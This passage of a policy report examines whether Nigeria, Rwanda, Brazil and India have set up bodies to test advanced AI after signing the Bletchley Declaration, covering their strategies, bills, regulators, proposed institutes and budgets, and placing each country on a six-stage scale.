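Nigeria's strategy may also lack a safety institute because its drafters seem to have had much less contact with foreign institutes than Kenya did. In Kenya, that contact was a likely source of the idea. The final version of NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists about 150 contributors, mostly from universities, government and technology companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. None comes from a foreign safety institute, though one works at Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), a technology policy centre.

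### Nigeria's AI centre and National AI Trust

The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) is the most likely place for a Nigerian testing unit. The government set it up in November 2020 under the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which carries out the ministry's technology policy. Buza and Taha describe NCAIR as the state's designated body for AI research, capacity building and governance. The ministry's draft describes it as a research and innovation facility that also works on robots, drones and connected devices, and is meant to encourage new businesses and jobs.

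The centre predates the Bletchley Declaration by three years, so its existence can't be used to judge the effect of signing. A new evaluation team there would be better evidence, but the centre has not announced one.

The newer National AI Trust dates from February 2025. According to the OECD's policy database, its members are ten AI experts and two ministers, and its job is to raise resources, provide oversight and guide AI development. It is also supposed to direct investment towards important parts of the economy. The Trust could recommend a laboratory and help pay for it, but it is too small and too senior to run tests itself. iAfrica reported that Tijani wanted the Trust to help give Africa a voice in how AI develops internationally. That is a diplomatic role, much like that of Kenya's technology envoy.

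### What the two-year review counts

In April 2026, NCAIR (2026) published a review of the two years since the strategy workshop. Its main figures are more than 700,000 people reached by AI training and over $1.85 billion in investment commitments. Data centres account for more than $1.6 billion of the total, much of it from private companies such as the telecoms operator MTN.

The review covers dozens of programmes and events, but its table of contents lists no federal unit that tests AI models. The closest entry is a platform in Lagos for governing and assessing generative AI. Other entries include a draft code of practice from NITDA and an ethical AI framework. Nigeria's contribution to the International AI Safety Report appears under "Research and Recognition", with prizes and global rankings.

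Money alone does not explain the gap. The review lists a federal programme of research clusters worth ₦12 billion (roughly $8 million), not far below the American institute's $10 million in 2024. Nigeria could presumably have paid for a small evaluation team if ministers had wanted one. However, the journalist Balogun cites a 2025 report on African AI policy which found that Nigeria was carrying out its strategy impressively but fell short on committed funding. Several of the larger programmes also depend on outside partners, including a $7.5 million fund to scale up local AI projects, unveiled with the Gates Foundation.

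Tijani warned readers of the review that "not every activity" in it resulted from the strategy, though he thought the strategy had given people direction and confidence. If he does not credit all this activity to a detailed national plan, there is even less reason to credit it to a declaration that the plan mentions briefly.

Some of the work would still be useful to evaluators. Nigeria has launched N-ATLAS, a government-backed language model that works in several languages, and Nigerian groups have produced more than 6,000 hours of speech data. Engineers who build a model for Nigerian languages have many of the skills needed to test a foreign model.

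### Bills without public texts

Nigeria has no AI law, but members of the National Assembly have introduced several bills. Buza and Taha describe three that would affect AI in general:

- **The National AI Regulatory Authority Bill**, introduced in October 2024, combines four earlier proposals. It would create a central authority to enforce AI policies and standards, and an institute for AI and robotics studies.
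- **The National AI Commission Bill**, introduced in the Senate in February 2025, would create a separate regulator.
- **The Nigerian AI Bill**, introduced in October 2025, would set rules for developing and using AI ethically.

The full texts of Nigeria's bills are not public, so the bills cannot be used to place the country at stage 2. A bill counts at that stage only if it would require some body to evaluate advanced AI. An authority that enforces standards might do this, or it might only inspect paperwork from companies. The bills also overlap, so passing all of them unchanged would make little sense.

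### Nigerian regulators and local risks

Existing regulators have gone further than the AI bodies. In June 2025, the Central Bank of Nigeria adopted standards for the automated systems that banks use against money laundering. The standards require independent validation of AI models every year, including checks for accuracy, fairness, bias and performance drift. Banks, mobile money operators and payment companies must use automated systems from March 2028.

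The data protection rules that took effect in September 2025 work in a similar way. Organisations that use AI to process personal data must test their tools in a low-risk setting before deployment, monitor them afterwards, and stop using them if they cannot reduce the risks enough. Federal institutions also need NITDA's approval before they buy AI-enabled systems worth ₦10 million or more.

This is fairly good evidence for the local-priorities view, and it resembles localisation as Acharya describes it, with established institutions taking on new tasks. A biased or inaccurate fraud detector can freeze an innocent customer's account, and Nigeria will have a rule requiring an independent check for such faults. But both sets of rules require companies to arrange the checks. The state is building little capacity to run tests itself, and its officials may struggle to tell a thorough validation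 report from a poor one. There is also no sign that the declaration prompted these rules. The data protection rules implement an act from June 2023, before the summit.

### Safety groups outside the Nigerian government

AI Safety Nigeria is a new group outside government that runs a fellowship, reading groups, workshops and boot camps for researchers and policymakers. It also worked with Digital Policy Alert on the survey by Buza and Taha. NCAIR included it in the two-year review as part of the country's wider AI community.

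The same is true of the Nigeria AI Collective, which Tijani unveiled when he announced the strategy's launch. Nairametrics calls it a community of practice that will support the strategy while keeping ethics and safety central. The philanthropic organisation Luminate gave $1.5 million to launch it. Neither group counts towards Nigeria's stage, but both could matter later. AI Safety Nigeria is training people whom a public institute could hire, and its members could become the credible local advocates that Acharya says an imported idea needs.

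### Rwanda planned its AI governance before Bletchley

Rwanda's Cabinet approved a national AI policy in April 2023, about seven months before the summit. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation and the utilities regulator, RURA, developed it with support from C4IR, the German development agency GIZ and The Future Society, a non-profit. *The National AI Policy* (2023) sets out 14 recommendations in six areas, from skills and computing power to ethics.

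Under Rwanda's AI policy, the ministry was to open a Responsible AI Office in the first year to coordinate the work and monitor progress. RURA was to start regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. The ministry described these as a "controlled testing environment" for developing or evaluating AI in line with Rwanda's ethical guidelines.

Regulators can learn a good deal about a local start-up's product from a sandbox, but less about a foreign model that people in Rwanda already use, because its developer has no reason to enter the scheme. The plan shows that Rwandan officials were interested in checking AI systems before their invitation to the Bletchley summit.

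The policy also helps to explain why Rwanda signed. The ministry wanted to shape responsible AI principles in international forums, and it measured success partly by the number of AI governance platforms in which Rwanda was an official member. Attending a new summit on AI safety fitted that aim. Rwanda's signature may therefore have been more a result of its existing policy than a cause of later policy, which would be consistent with a selection effect.

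### The Kigali summit and the Africa Declaration

In April 2025, Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, which produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Okolo and Raji counted 49 African Union members that endorsed it, while *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency* (Nkurunziza, 2026) gives 54 countries.

The signatories committed to responsible national AI policies in line with the African Union's continental strategy, and to systems for governing data across sectors. They also planned an Africa AI Council for cooperation between governments, alongside the proposed $60 billion fund. None of the main commitments that Buza and Taha list concerns testing AI models, so a government could carry out all of them and still be at stage 0.

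The declaration still matters for testing because the Council could host a shared laboratory. Nigeria is one of the Council's first 15 members, according to its two-year review, so it could support a regional institute without first building a national one.

The national agency that Rwanda approved in 2026 could be a response to the Kigali summit, the African Union's strategy or Rwanda's own 2023 policy, rather than to the Bletchley declaration. All three are closer to the agency's mandate than anything in the Bletchley text.

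### Rwanda's National AI Agency

Rwanda's Cabinet approved the National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026. iAfrica reported that the agency is the country's first institution devoted entirely to AI and takes over the duties of the ministry's AI Office.

Published descriptions of the mandate of Rwanda's National Artificial Intelligence Agency differ on safety. According to RADIOTV10's *Key things to know about Rwanda's newly established National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office listed government transformation, research, skills, ethics, industry growth, commercialisation and global engagement. *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, in the Kigali newspaper The New Times, gives nearly the same list but has "ethics and safety" instead of "ethics". Neither list includes testing or evaluation.

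Paula Ingabire, the technology minister, described the new agency to the newspaper as the country's "central engine for AI implementation" and named five problems for it to solve: slow implementation and shortages of usable data, computing power, talent and investment. All five are obstacles to using AI rather than harms it might cause. She contrasted the agency with C4IR, which works on policy, governance and regulatory experiments, so C4IR might be a more natural place for evaluators.

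The agency is still being set up. On 27 October 2026, Kagame appointed three senior officials to run operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships (allAfrica, *Rwanda: National Ai Agency Gets New Leaders*, 2026). The operations chief, Olivier Twagirayezu, previously directed the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which supports practical uses of AI in health, education and farming. None of the three posts is for safety, and the government has not announced an evaluation team.

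Rwanda also has not published a budget for the agency. The Scaling Hub has about 25 billion Rwandan francs, or $17 million (Njoya, 2026, *Rwanda Launches Dedicated AI Agency to Drive Investment and Innovation*). The money comes from partners such as the Gates Foundation and is for developing and deploying AI. A safety team would also have to compete for scarce specialists and computing power. UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* (2026) found that the country had few advanced AI specialists and faced high computing costs.

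### Promotion and enforcement in Rwanda

Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, argued in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026) that the agency's mandate seems to favour promotion over enforcement. Rwanda has no binding AI law, and it is unclear whether the agency can force a company to do anything. Mugisha wants an AI act that would require developers and users of risky systems to assess them continuously.

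His examples are cars with self-driving hardware, which dealers already sell in Rwanda although nobody has certified those features for use there, and humanoid robots, for which companies are collecting data in the country. He also defends the government's early emphasis on skills, because regulators need to understand why a model behaved as it did to judge whether it meets the rules. Training people first is sensible, but it justifies delay only if some of them eventually become evaluators.

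An evaluation team might be most useful in health care. In February 2026, Rwanda launched an AI application that listens to consultations and helps doctors and nurses decide on treatment. It is part of Horizon 1000, a project of the government, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI that aims to reach 1,000 health facilities across Africa by 2028. Someone should check whether the application interprets Kinyarwanda speakers correctly and how often its advice is wrong. That evaluator should be independent, because an agency whose success depends on spreading such tools would have an incentive to downplay bad results.

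### Why these bodies do not yet count

A general AI agency counts as a safety institution only if some of its staff are assigned to evaluate advanced AI. It can also promote AI, provided its evaluators are free to publish unwelcome findings. Nigeria's and Rwanda's bodies do not qualify because nobody has publicly given them the task of evaluating advanced AI.

| Body | Origin | Main work | Known duty to evaluate advanced AI |
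|---|---|---|---|
| NCAIR, Nigeria | Set up under NITDA, November 2020 | Research, training and innovation | None |
| National AI Trust, Nigeria | Established by the government, February 2025 | Investment, oversight and guidance | None |
| Responsible AI Office, Rwanda | National AI policy, April 2023 | Coordinating the policy | None |
| National AI Agency, Rwanda | Cabinet decision, June 2026 | Putting AI to use and building the industry | None, though one newspaper's account of the mandate includes "safety" |

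On the public record, Nigeria is at stage 0. It would move to stage 2 if one of its bills turned out to give a regulator the job of testing models. Rwanda is also at stage 0, though less clearly. A generous reader could count its planned sandboxes as a testing function and put it at stage 1, but Rwanda would then have reached that stage before it signed anything. The Cabinet's decision would have taken Rwanda straight to stage 3 if it had given the agency the task of evaluation.

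Of the three African governments at Bletchley, only Kenya has proposed a safety institute, and only Kenya is a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya planned its institute in a strategy that does not mention its signing of the Bletchley Declaration. Nigeria cited its own signature in a national strategy but planned no institute. This suggests that working regularly with foreign institutes does more than signing a declaration to lead a government to plan its own institute. However, three countries are too few to prove this, and Kenya was already ahead on AI safety before the summits.

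The theory of decoupling fits Nigeria and Rwanda poorly, because neither country has built a safety institute for show. Both have built bodies to spread the use of AI and openly describe them that way. Signing the declarations seems to have changed little in either country, as the symbolic view holds. Nigeria's banking and data rules support the local-priorities view better than anything in Rwanda does, since Rwanda's ethical principles are not yet binding.

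Both governments could start testing without founding another institution. Nigeria could add a small evaluation team to NCAIR, and Rwanda could add one to its new agency while its managers are still hiring.

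## Brazil, Indonesia, Chile and the Philippines: what governments set up after signing

Brazil has no AI safety institute, but it has less need than Nigeria or Rwanda to found a new institution. It already has a data protection agency, a national measurement institute with its own AI centre, and a plan to invest about R$23 billion (roughly $4 billion) in AI. Its politicians have concentrated on a law that would let regulators audit AI systems, so Brazil is a good test of whether a regulator could do the work the summit declarations describe. There is too little evidence on Indonesia, Chile and the Philippines to place any of them on the six-stage scale.

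### How a regulator differs from a safety institute

A regulator checks whether companies follow the rules and can punish those that don't. Staff at a safety institute test AI models to find out what they can do and how they fail, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Similarly, a food inspector can close a restaurant, but someone in a laboratory has to test the chicken for salmonella.

Safety institutes and regulators also get their information differently. Kore and Dhawan argue in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that institutes can collaborate with developers because they focus on evaluation and leave enforcement to others. A company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to an institute that cannot fine it, but if the company refuses, the institute can do little. A regulator can demand documents and order changes, though it may lack staff who can tell whether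 the documents are accurate.

Kore and Dhawan report that some critics fear governments will use safety institutes to delay or replace stricter rules. In Brazil, by contrast, legislators have spent years on rules, but it is less clear who would evaluate AI systems.

One organisation can handle both testing and enforcement. Brazil's measurement institute, Inmetro, already does this for ordinary products, as the Brazilian think tank CEBRI explains in a report on safety institutes. Inspectors take samples of goods on sale and send them to accredited laboratories for testing. If a product fails, the authorities can start proceedings against the company. The European Commission has a similar arrangement for large online platforms. Its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in April 2023, inspects and tests the platforms' algorithms, and the Commission uses the findings to enforce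 its Digital Services Act.

### Brazil's AI bill

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Bill 2338 in May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 proposed amendments and a deal between the parties. The bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets different rules for each level.

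The bill then slowed. The Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). A special committee there held twelve public hearings between May and September that year, according to the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote on the AI bill, saying that the deputies were still drafting their text and first needed an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The deputy in charge of the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). He still held that job on 25 August, in the middle of an election campaign, according to PB Agora's profile of his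 work on the bill, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). Brazil still had no general AI law at that point, almost three years after Bletchley.

Senado Federal's *Política Nacional de Inteligência Artificial* (2025), an evaluation of AI policy for the Senate's science and technology committee, lists duties in the bill on technical reliability, cybersecurity, incident management and testing before deployment. Those responsible for high-risk systems would also have to document how the systems work, record harmful events and provide for human intervention. If a system caused proven or potentially irreversible harm, they might have to suspend it immediately.

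Most of these are duties for the organisations that build or use AI. As with Nigeria's rules for banks, a company would test its own system or pay someone else to do it. Whether Brazilian state agencies learn to test AI systems themselves depends on how they check the companies' work.

### The oversight system the government proposed

On 8 December 2025, President Lula's government sent Congress a separate bill to set up the SIA, a national system for the development, regulation and governance of AI. The system was already part of Bill 2338, but ministers argued that the executive should propose how to organise its own agencies. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025), a request for a legal opinion from the Brazilian bar institute (IAB), reproduces the bill and the ministers' explanation.

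A council of up to five ministers and the head of the data protection agency, ANPD, would set policy. Two committees would advise it, one of scientists and the other of people from business and civil society. Existing regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors, such as health or finance. ANPD would write general rules and act as "residual regulator", with full powers over AI in any activity that has no regulator of its own.

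ANPD would therefore set standards for the other regulators while competing with some of them for jurisdiction, and these two roles could conflict. In a November 2025 legal opinion, Data Privacy Brasil asked how the residual role would fit with a power to set parameters that sector regulators must follow. A dispute could easily arise over, for example, a chatbot that gives both medical and financial advice.

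Several of the proposed powers bear on testing:

- ANPD and the sector regulators could audit high-risk AI applications, or order someone else to audit them, to check compliance with the law. They could do the same for applications with significant legal effects.
- They would receive records of significant security incidents that auditors could check.
- They could designate general-purpose models on the market as being of "material relevance".
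- They could jointly investigate models and applications if they had well-founded suspicions of a violation.
- ANPD could accredit outside institutions to get access to data for audits and research.

Another article would allow federal bodies to support infrastructure for evaluating the safety and transparency of AI models and applications. This is the bill's closest match to the Bletchley signatories' phrase "tools for safety testing". The support would be optional, and the article lists it alongside cloud computing, local manufacturing and accessible technology for older people. The bill does not create a body to build or run the infrastructure, or provide money for it.

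Neither the bill nor the ministers' explanation cites a summit text. The ministers mention privacy, bias, intellectual property, economic development, national sovereignty and the debate in Congress over Bill 2338. Nigeria's draft strategy used that country's signature as a credential, but the ministers did not do even that with Brazil's.

### Could a regulator do what the declarations describe?

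For Brazil, the relevant text is the Bletchley Declaration, with its evaluation metrics, testing tools and public sector capability.

A regulator could develop metrics. ANPD would issue general guidance on conformity assessment, which means checking that a system meets set requirements. It would also have stronger legal powers than the British institute, which cannot order an audit. In Kenya, the AI commissioner proposed in the Senate might have had a similar advantage.

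Safety evaluations often aim to discover dangers that nobody yet has grounds to suspect, but ANPD would have to meet legal conditions before it could start testing. Suppose a foreign company releases a model that can help an amateur break into Brazilian banks. A safety institute could test the model on the day of release simply to find out whether it had this ability. A Brazilian regulator would first have to show that the application was high-risk or had significant legal effects, and that an audit was needed to check compliance. A joint investigation would require well-founded suspicion that someone had broken the law.

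Regulators could treat some testing as part of their power to designate general-purpose models, since they can hardly decide whether a model is important without learning something about what it can do. However, the government's bill contains no method for making that decision. If Congress gave ANPD an explicit right to test any model it had designated, most of the legal gap would close.

Staffing would still be a problem. ANPD could order audits instead of carrying them out, so it could use its powers for years without employing anyone who knows how to red-team a model. Article 12 of the bill would let sector regulators require a qualified technical expert for high-risk applications, but that person would be responsible for the application and would not be a state evaluator.

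Access to data is another weak point. The competition authority, Cade, would have the clearest power to make developers open up their training, validation and test data, but only when investigating economic offences. ANPD could ask public bodies about the training data behind their high-risk systems. It is odd that Cade's power would be stronger than ANPD's, though this matters less than the lack of staff, because testers can learn a lot about a model without seeing its training data.

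A regulator could also find it harder to publish its findings. The bill guarantees that information from audits stays confidential, and it protects trade secrets. Safety institutes also keep secrets, but a regulator has more reason to withhold its findings because it may later have to defend a fine in court. Brazil could not reach stage 5 without published findings.

A regulator with audit powers could do much of what the Bletchley signatories described if it had its own evaluators and a right to test systems without grounds for suspicion, but the Brazilian proposal gives ANPD neither. The proposal is much better suited to the harms that worry Deepak P., such as hiring software that rejects women. ANPD could audit such software even if it had never malfunctioned. If Congress passes the law and ANPD uses it, Brazil will have a serious form of independent checking that the six stages don't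 cover.

### The national AI plan and its R$40 million centre

Money for testing is more likely to come from the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan, or PBIA. The science ministry presented it to Lula in July 2024 and published the final version in 2025, according to *Final Version* (2025), a notice from the national scientific computing laboratory (LNCC). The plan runs to 2028 and covers computing infrastructure, training, public services, business innovation, and support for regulation and governance.

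The Senate's evaluators describe the R$23 billion as an estimate that combines the federal budget, public and private credit, and contributions from companies and partner institutions. In the science ministry's presentation, *Plano Brasileiro de IA*, the annual federal budget supplies R$2.9 billion, not counting grants from the national science and technology fund. That sum is also a projection, which the government has to confirm every year.

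The plan includes a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI. According to CEBRI, the centre would work to make the AI systems used in Brazil easier to explain, audit and supervise. It is the closest thing to a testing body in any official Brazilian plan. Its name and focus on transparency resemble those of the European centre more than those of the British institute.

In April 2025 minutes, the Brazilian government listed a planned investment of R$40 million (roughly $7 million) in the centre, less than 0.2% of the plan's total. All of it was to come from the science and technology fund. The same minutes list R$260 million for a national centre for AI in industry and R$9.1 billion for AI projects that serve the government's industrial policy.

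Brazil's allocation is a small share of a very large plan, but it could still pay for a useful laboratory. Singapore's institute gets about S$10 million ($7.5 million) a year, according to CEBRI. The Brazilian allocation would fund a body of that size for only about a year, or a team a quarter as large for four years.

It is unclear whether the centre has opened or received any of the money. Siqueira's August 2025 presentation, *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*, describes a working group led by the science ministry that must report every year on how the government is carrying out the plan. Those reports would be a regular opportunity to check on the centre and its funding.

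The government is giving far more attention to computing power. On 20 August 2026 it announced a R$2.2 billion package for AI infrastructure, including around R$1 billion for a supercomputer (Lusa, *Brazil*, 2026). The supercomputer would cost about 25 times as much as the transparency centre. Evaluators could use a small part of its capacity to test large open-weight models, which most signatories cannot do at home, but somebody would have to employ them and reserve time on the machine.

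### Is Brazil forming a safety institute?

Kore and Dhawan wrote in 2025 that a second wave of safety institutes was emerging in countries including India, Canada, Germany, Israel and Brazil. They say Brazil used the Paris summit to announce an institute focused on environmental applications of AI, but they give no source for the announcement.

There are good reasons to doubt that this announcement meant a Brazilian safety institute was on the way. CEBRI's September 2025 report states that Brazil has none. It discusses the Paris summit at length and includes a section on Brazil, but it doesn't mention any such announcement. Its researchers were arguing for a Brazilian institute, so they had every reason to mention one that the government had already promised.

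Kore and Dhawan also write that the Bletchley Declaration formalised the idea of AI safety institutes, although the signatories did not mention institutes in it. This makes their account less reliable but doesn't prove them wrong about Brazil, and a minister may well have announced something in Paris. But an institute that uses AI to protect forests or forecast floods would be a safety institution only if its staff also evaluated advanced AI. On the available evidence, Brazil should not be on the list.

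### A Brazilian proposal with "opportunities" in its name

Brazil has a detailed proposal for an institute, but it comes from outside government. ITS Rio, a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, developed the plan with CEBRI's support and summarises it in *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* (2025). Microsoft paid for part of the work.

The proposed institute would be a technical and advisory body. Its experts would adapt existing evaluation methods to Brazil, test the tools, and advise government and industry about risks and opportunities. CEBRI's text calls it a "centre of centres" that would connect Brazilian laboratories with one another and with institutes abroad. ANPD and Inmetro would keep their current work, and the institute would do what the existing bodies cannot manage, alone or together.

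ITS Rio wanted "opportunities" in the name partly because its researchers saw the Paris summit as a turn from risk towards innovation, energy and investment. They also noted that Britain had dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name. They worried that if "safety" and "security" were left vague, governments could turn ordinary questions about AI into matters of national security and so shut down public debate about development.

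This is localisation as Acharya described it, led by people he would probably call insider proponents. They took a foreign model, kept its reliance on technical experts and evaluation tools, and tied it to Brazil's interest in economic growth. As with Rwanda's new agency, staff who promote AI may be slow to publish bad results.

The governance plan carries a similar risk. ITS Rio wants an institute that neither the government nor the private sector controls alone, so that no single group can capture it. That could protect its evaluators from political pressure. But Microsoft and other developers would have an interest in the results, so the institute would need strict rules to keep them out of tests of their own products. It would also need government backing to count as a public safety institution.

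The proposal is the clearest sign of the summits' influence in Brazil. Its researchers studied the institutes that followed Bletchley and Seoul, and mentioned Brazil's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration only in a few bracketed words. The summits seem to have influenced the proposal through the example of other countries' institutes.

### Brazil is at stage 1

Four bodies, real or proposed, could do some testing in Brazil.

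| Body | Origin | Money for testing | Relevant task | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANPD | Existing agency; new powers in the government's bill of December 2025 | None in the bill | Audit high-risk applications | Powers proposed |
| National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI | National AI plan | R$40 million planned | Help to audit and supervise AI in use | Planned; opening unconfirmed |
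| Inmetro's AI centre | Set up inside Inmetro by 2025 | Unknown | Research so that people can use AI products safely | Exists |
| AI Safety and Opportunities Institute | ITS Rio, September 2025 | None | Adapt and test evaluation methods | Proposed by a think tank |

Brazil is at stage 1 because an official government plan includes the transparency centre, whose role is close to a testing function. The bill does not move Brazil to stage 2, because it covers auditing applications for legal compliance and would not require anyone to evaluate advanced models.

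This rating could be too low, most likely because of Inmetro's AI centre. The centre belongs to the directorate for scientific metrology, the science of measurement, which CEBRI says does research on the safety and reliability of AI. The American AI safety institute also started inside a national measurement body, and a French metrology laboratory takes part in France's institute. If Inmetro told its centre to evaluate general-purpose models, Brazil would move straight to stage 3. But CEBRI describes no such task, and it knew about the centre when it concluded that Brazil had no safety institute.

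Signing at Bletchley probably had little to do with any of this. Brazil adopted a national AI strategy in April 2021, which the Senate's evaluators describe as the basis for the 2024 plan. Pacheco's bill also came before the summit. The order of events, the ministers' explanation and the emphasis on rights and domestic industry all fit the local-priorities view best. The signature changed little, as the symbolic view holds, but Brazil has been active on AI policy.

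### Indonesia, Chile and the Philippines are unrated

Indonesia's government has worked on a national AI roadmap and planned presidential regulations on AI, and legislators in Chile and the Philippines have considered AI bills. No search of these texts, or of the three countries' budgets and ministry websites, has been completed, so it is unknown whether any of the texts provides for a testing body or cites a summit declaration. The countries therefore should not be rated at stage 0, which requires a completed search that found nothing.

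CEBRI counted eight bodies in the first wave of safety institutes, between the Bletchley and Paris summits, and none was in Indonesia, Chile or the Philippines. None of the three countries was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes either. They therefore probably had no recognised safety institute by February 2025. These sources could have missed a small evaluation team inside a ministry, and they don't cover what the governments have done since then.

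Indonesia could reach stage 3 without a vote in parliament if a presidential regulation gave a body the task of evaluating advanced AI. A regulation that covered only ethics would not be enough. Indonesia may also find staff more easily than smaller signatories, since Okolo and Raji cite research that lists Jakarta and São Paulo as emerging centres for AI.

In Chile and the Philippines, the relevant evidence would be a clause that requires a ministry or agency to test models itself. A bill that only requires companies to assess their own systems, or lets a regulator inspect the paperwork, would leave the country where Brazil is now, with rules on the way but no clear answer about who will test the models. A Chilean AI bill modelled on the Santiago Declaration, which came before the Bletchley summit, would be little evidence of the summit's influence.

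## India, China and the Gulf states: signatories with larger AI budgets

A shortage of money might explain why Kenya's institute is still a draft and why Rwanda has no evaluators. India, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye help test that explanation because they also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but have larger budgets or AI industries of their own. India's government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and hosted the fourth summit a year later, but it set aside only about 0.2% of its national AI programme for safety.

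### How India's institute came about

On 7 March 2024, India's Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme for computing power, data, skills, start-ups and Indian AI models. One of its seven parts, "Safe & Trusted AI", was to produce technical tools, checklists and guidelines. The government's description of this part did not include an institute.

In August 2024 a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), made an early case for a national safety institute, arguing that it could give India's safety work the expertise and institutional backing it needed. Carnegie expected companies to approve, because domestic testing capacity could help counteract burdensome regulation and make it easier to work across markets. It also pointed out that India had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect advocates to use a norm in this way,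 but that does not show that the argument persuaded any official.

By December 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies about an AI safety institute. Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would choose its members. MeitY's written reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), answers neither question. It describes the IndiaAI Mission at length and mentions the consultation at the end.

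Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, announced the institute about six weeks later. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes the institute's purpose as addressing AI risks through research that uses Indian data and suits the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. At the same time, Vaishnaw offered AI developers more than 18,000 processors and called for proposals to build Indian models.

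Officials did not present the institute as a result of signing at Bletchley. When a parliamentary committee asked MeitY about international partnerships, the ministry listed the signature along with India's work in the G20 and the UN. It described the institute in a separate answer about ethical AI that did not mention any summit. Both answers appear in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

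### A hub that relies on its partners

The IndiaAI Safety Institute has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre coordinates work that other organisations carry out. Each of these partners sets up an IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell, and the centre gives it tasks that match its expertise. IndiaAI invited applications from universities, research bodies, start-ups and companies on 9 May 2025, and later extended the deadline by a month to 9 July.

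This design makes sense for India, which has many strong engineering schools and many languages. A university that already works on Telugu speech could test models in Telugu sooner than a new office in Delhi. The design is also cheap because the partners already have buildings and staff. ITS Rio's proposed "centre of centres" for Brazil uses the same idea.

The main drawback of relying on partners is that nobody may be responsible for testing a new model when it comes out. Partners take on projects, and a project team may break up when its grant ends. Adan and colleagues found this problem in all the African evaluation work they examined. India could avoid it by employing a few permanent evaluators at the centre.

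IndiaAI gives the institute four duties: research on tools, benchmarks and measurement systems; guidelines and frameworks for India; training; and preparing the country for next-generation AI. The list does not include evaluating advanced models. A team that builds benchmarks will normally run some models on them, but the institute could carry out all four duties without publishing a test.

Its independence is also doubtful. The IndiaAI Mission, which incubates the institute, also funds Indian AI models. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the government had picked 20 model proposals to support, including one from Sarvam AI with 105 billion parameters. According to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, part of this support is equity. The state could therefore own shares in companies whose models the institute ought to test. Rwanda's AI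 agency would face a similar conflict of interest if it evaluated the tools it promotes, but owning shares makes the problem worse. The government would need to give the institute separate management and a clear right to publish bad results.

### Thirteen projects

Most of the visible work consists of research projects that the government chose in two rounds. It selected the first eight before it announced the institute. IIT Jodhpur, one of India's national technology institutes, is studying how to make a model "unlearn" things. A team at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur is working on bias in health care systems.

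Three of the eight projects are closer to evaluation. Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit that lets people affected by an algorithm help audit it. IIIT Delhi and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre are developing tools to assess whether a model is fair. The centre is also working with the university Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham on Track-LLM, a framework for testing the transparency and risks of large language models.

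The government selected five of the more than 400 proposals submitted in the second round, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Three are about detecting fakes, such as cloned voices and forged signatures. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country* describes the other two as an evaluation of gender bias in language models for agriculture and a set of penetration-testing tools, which attack a model to find its weaknesses.

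The local-priorities view explains this choice of projects well. Voice fraud and biased farming advice can hurt many people in India now, and none of the thirteen projects is mainly about biological weapons or loss of control. The penetration-testing tools could still be useful for frontier models, since an attack that gets past one model's safeguards may work on another's.

These projects are mostly meant to produce tools. Neither their descriptions nor the institute's include test results for identifiable AI systems, so India is not at stage 5.

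A university and a company have produced the Indian evaluation work that looks most like an institute's. In August 2026, AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and Josh Talks AI launched the evaluation platform Voice of India. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) reports that the platform assesses AI systems on Indian languages, accents and dialects, as well as safety, cultural appropriateness and legal reasoning. If AI4Bharat became one of the institute's cells and published results under the institute's name, India would have a good claim to stage 5.

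### What India pays for safety

India's government planned to spend ₹10,371.92 crore (roughly $1.2 billion) on the IndiaAI Mission over five years. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published the breakdown of this budget.

| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Five-year budget (₹ crore) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre (Indian AI models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
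| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

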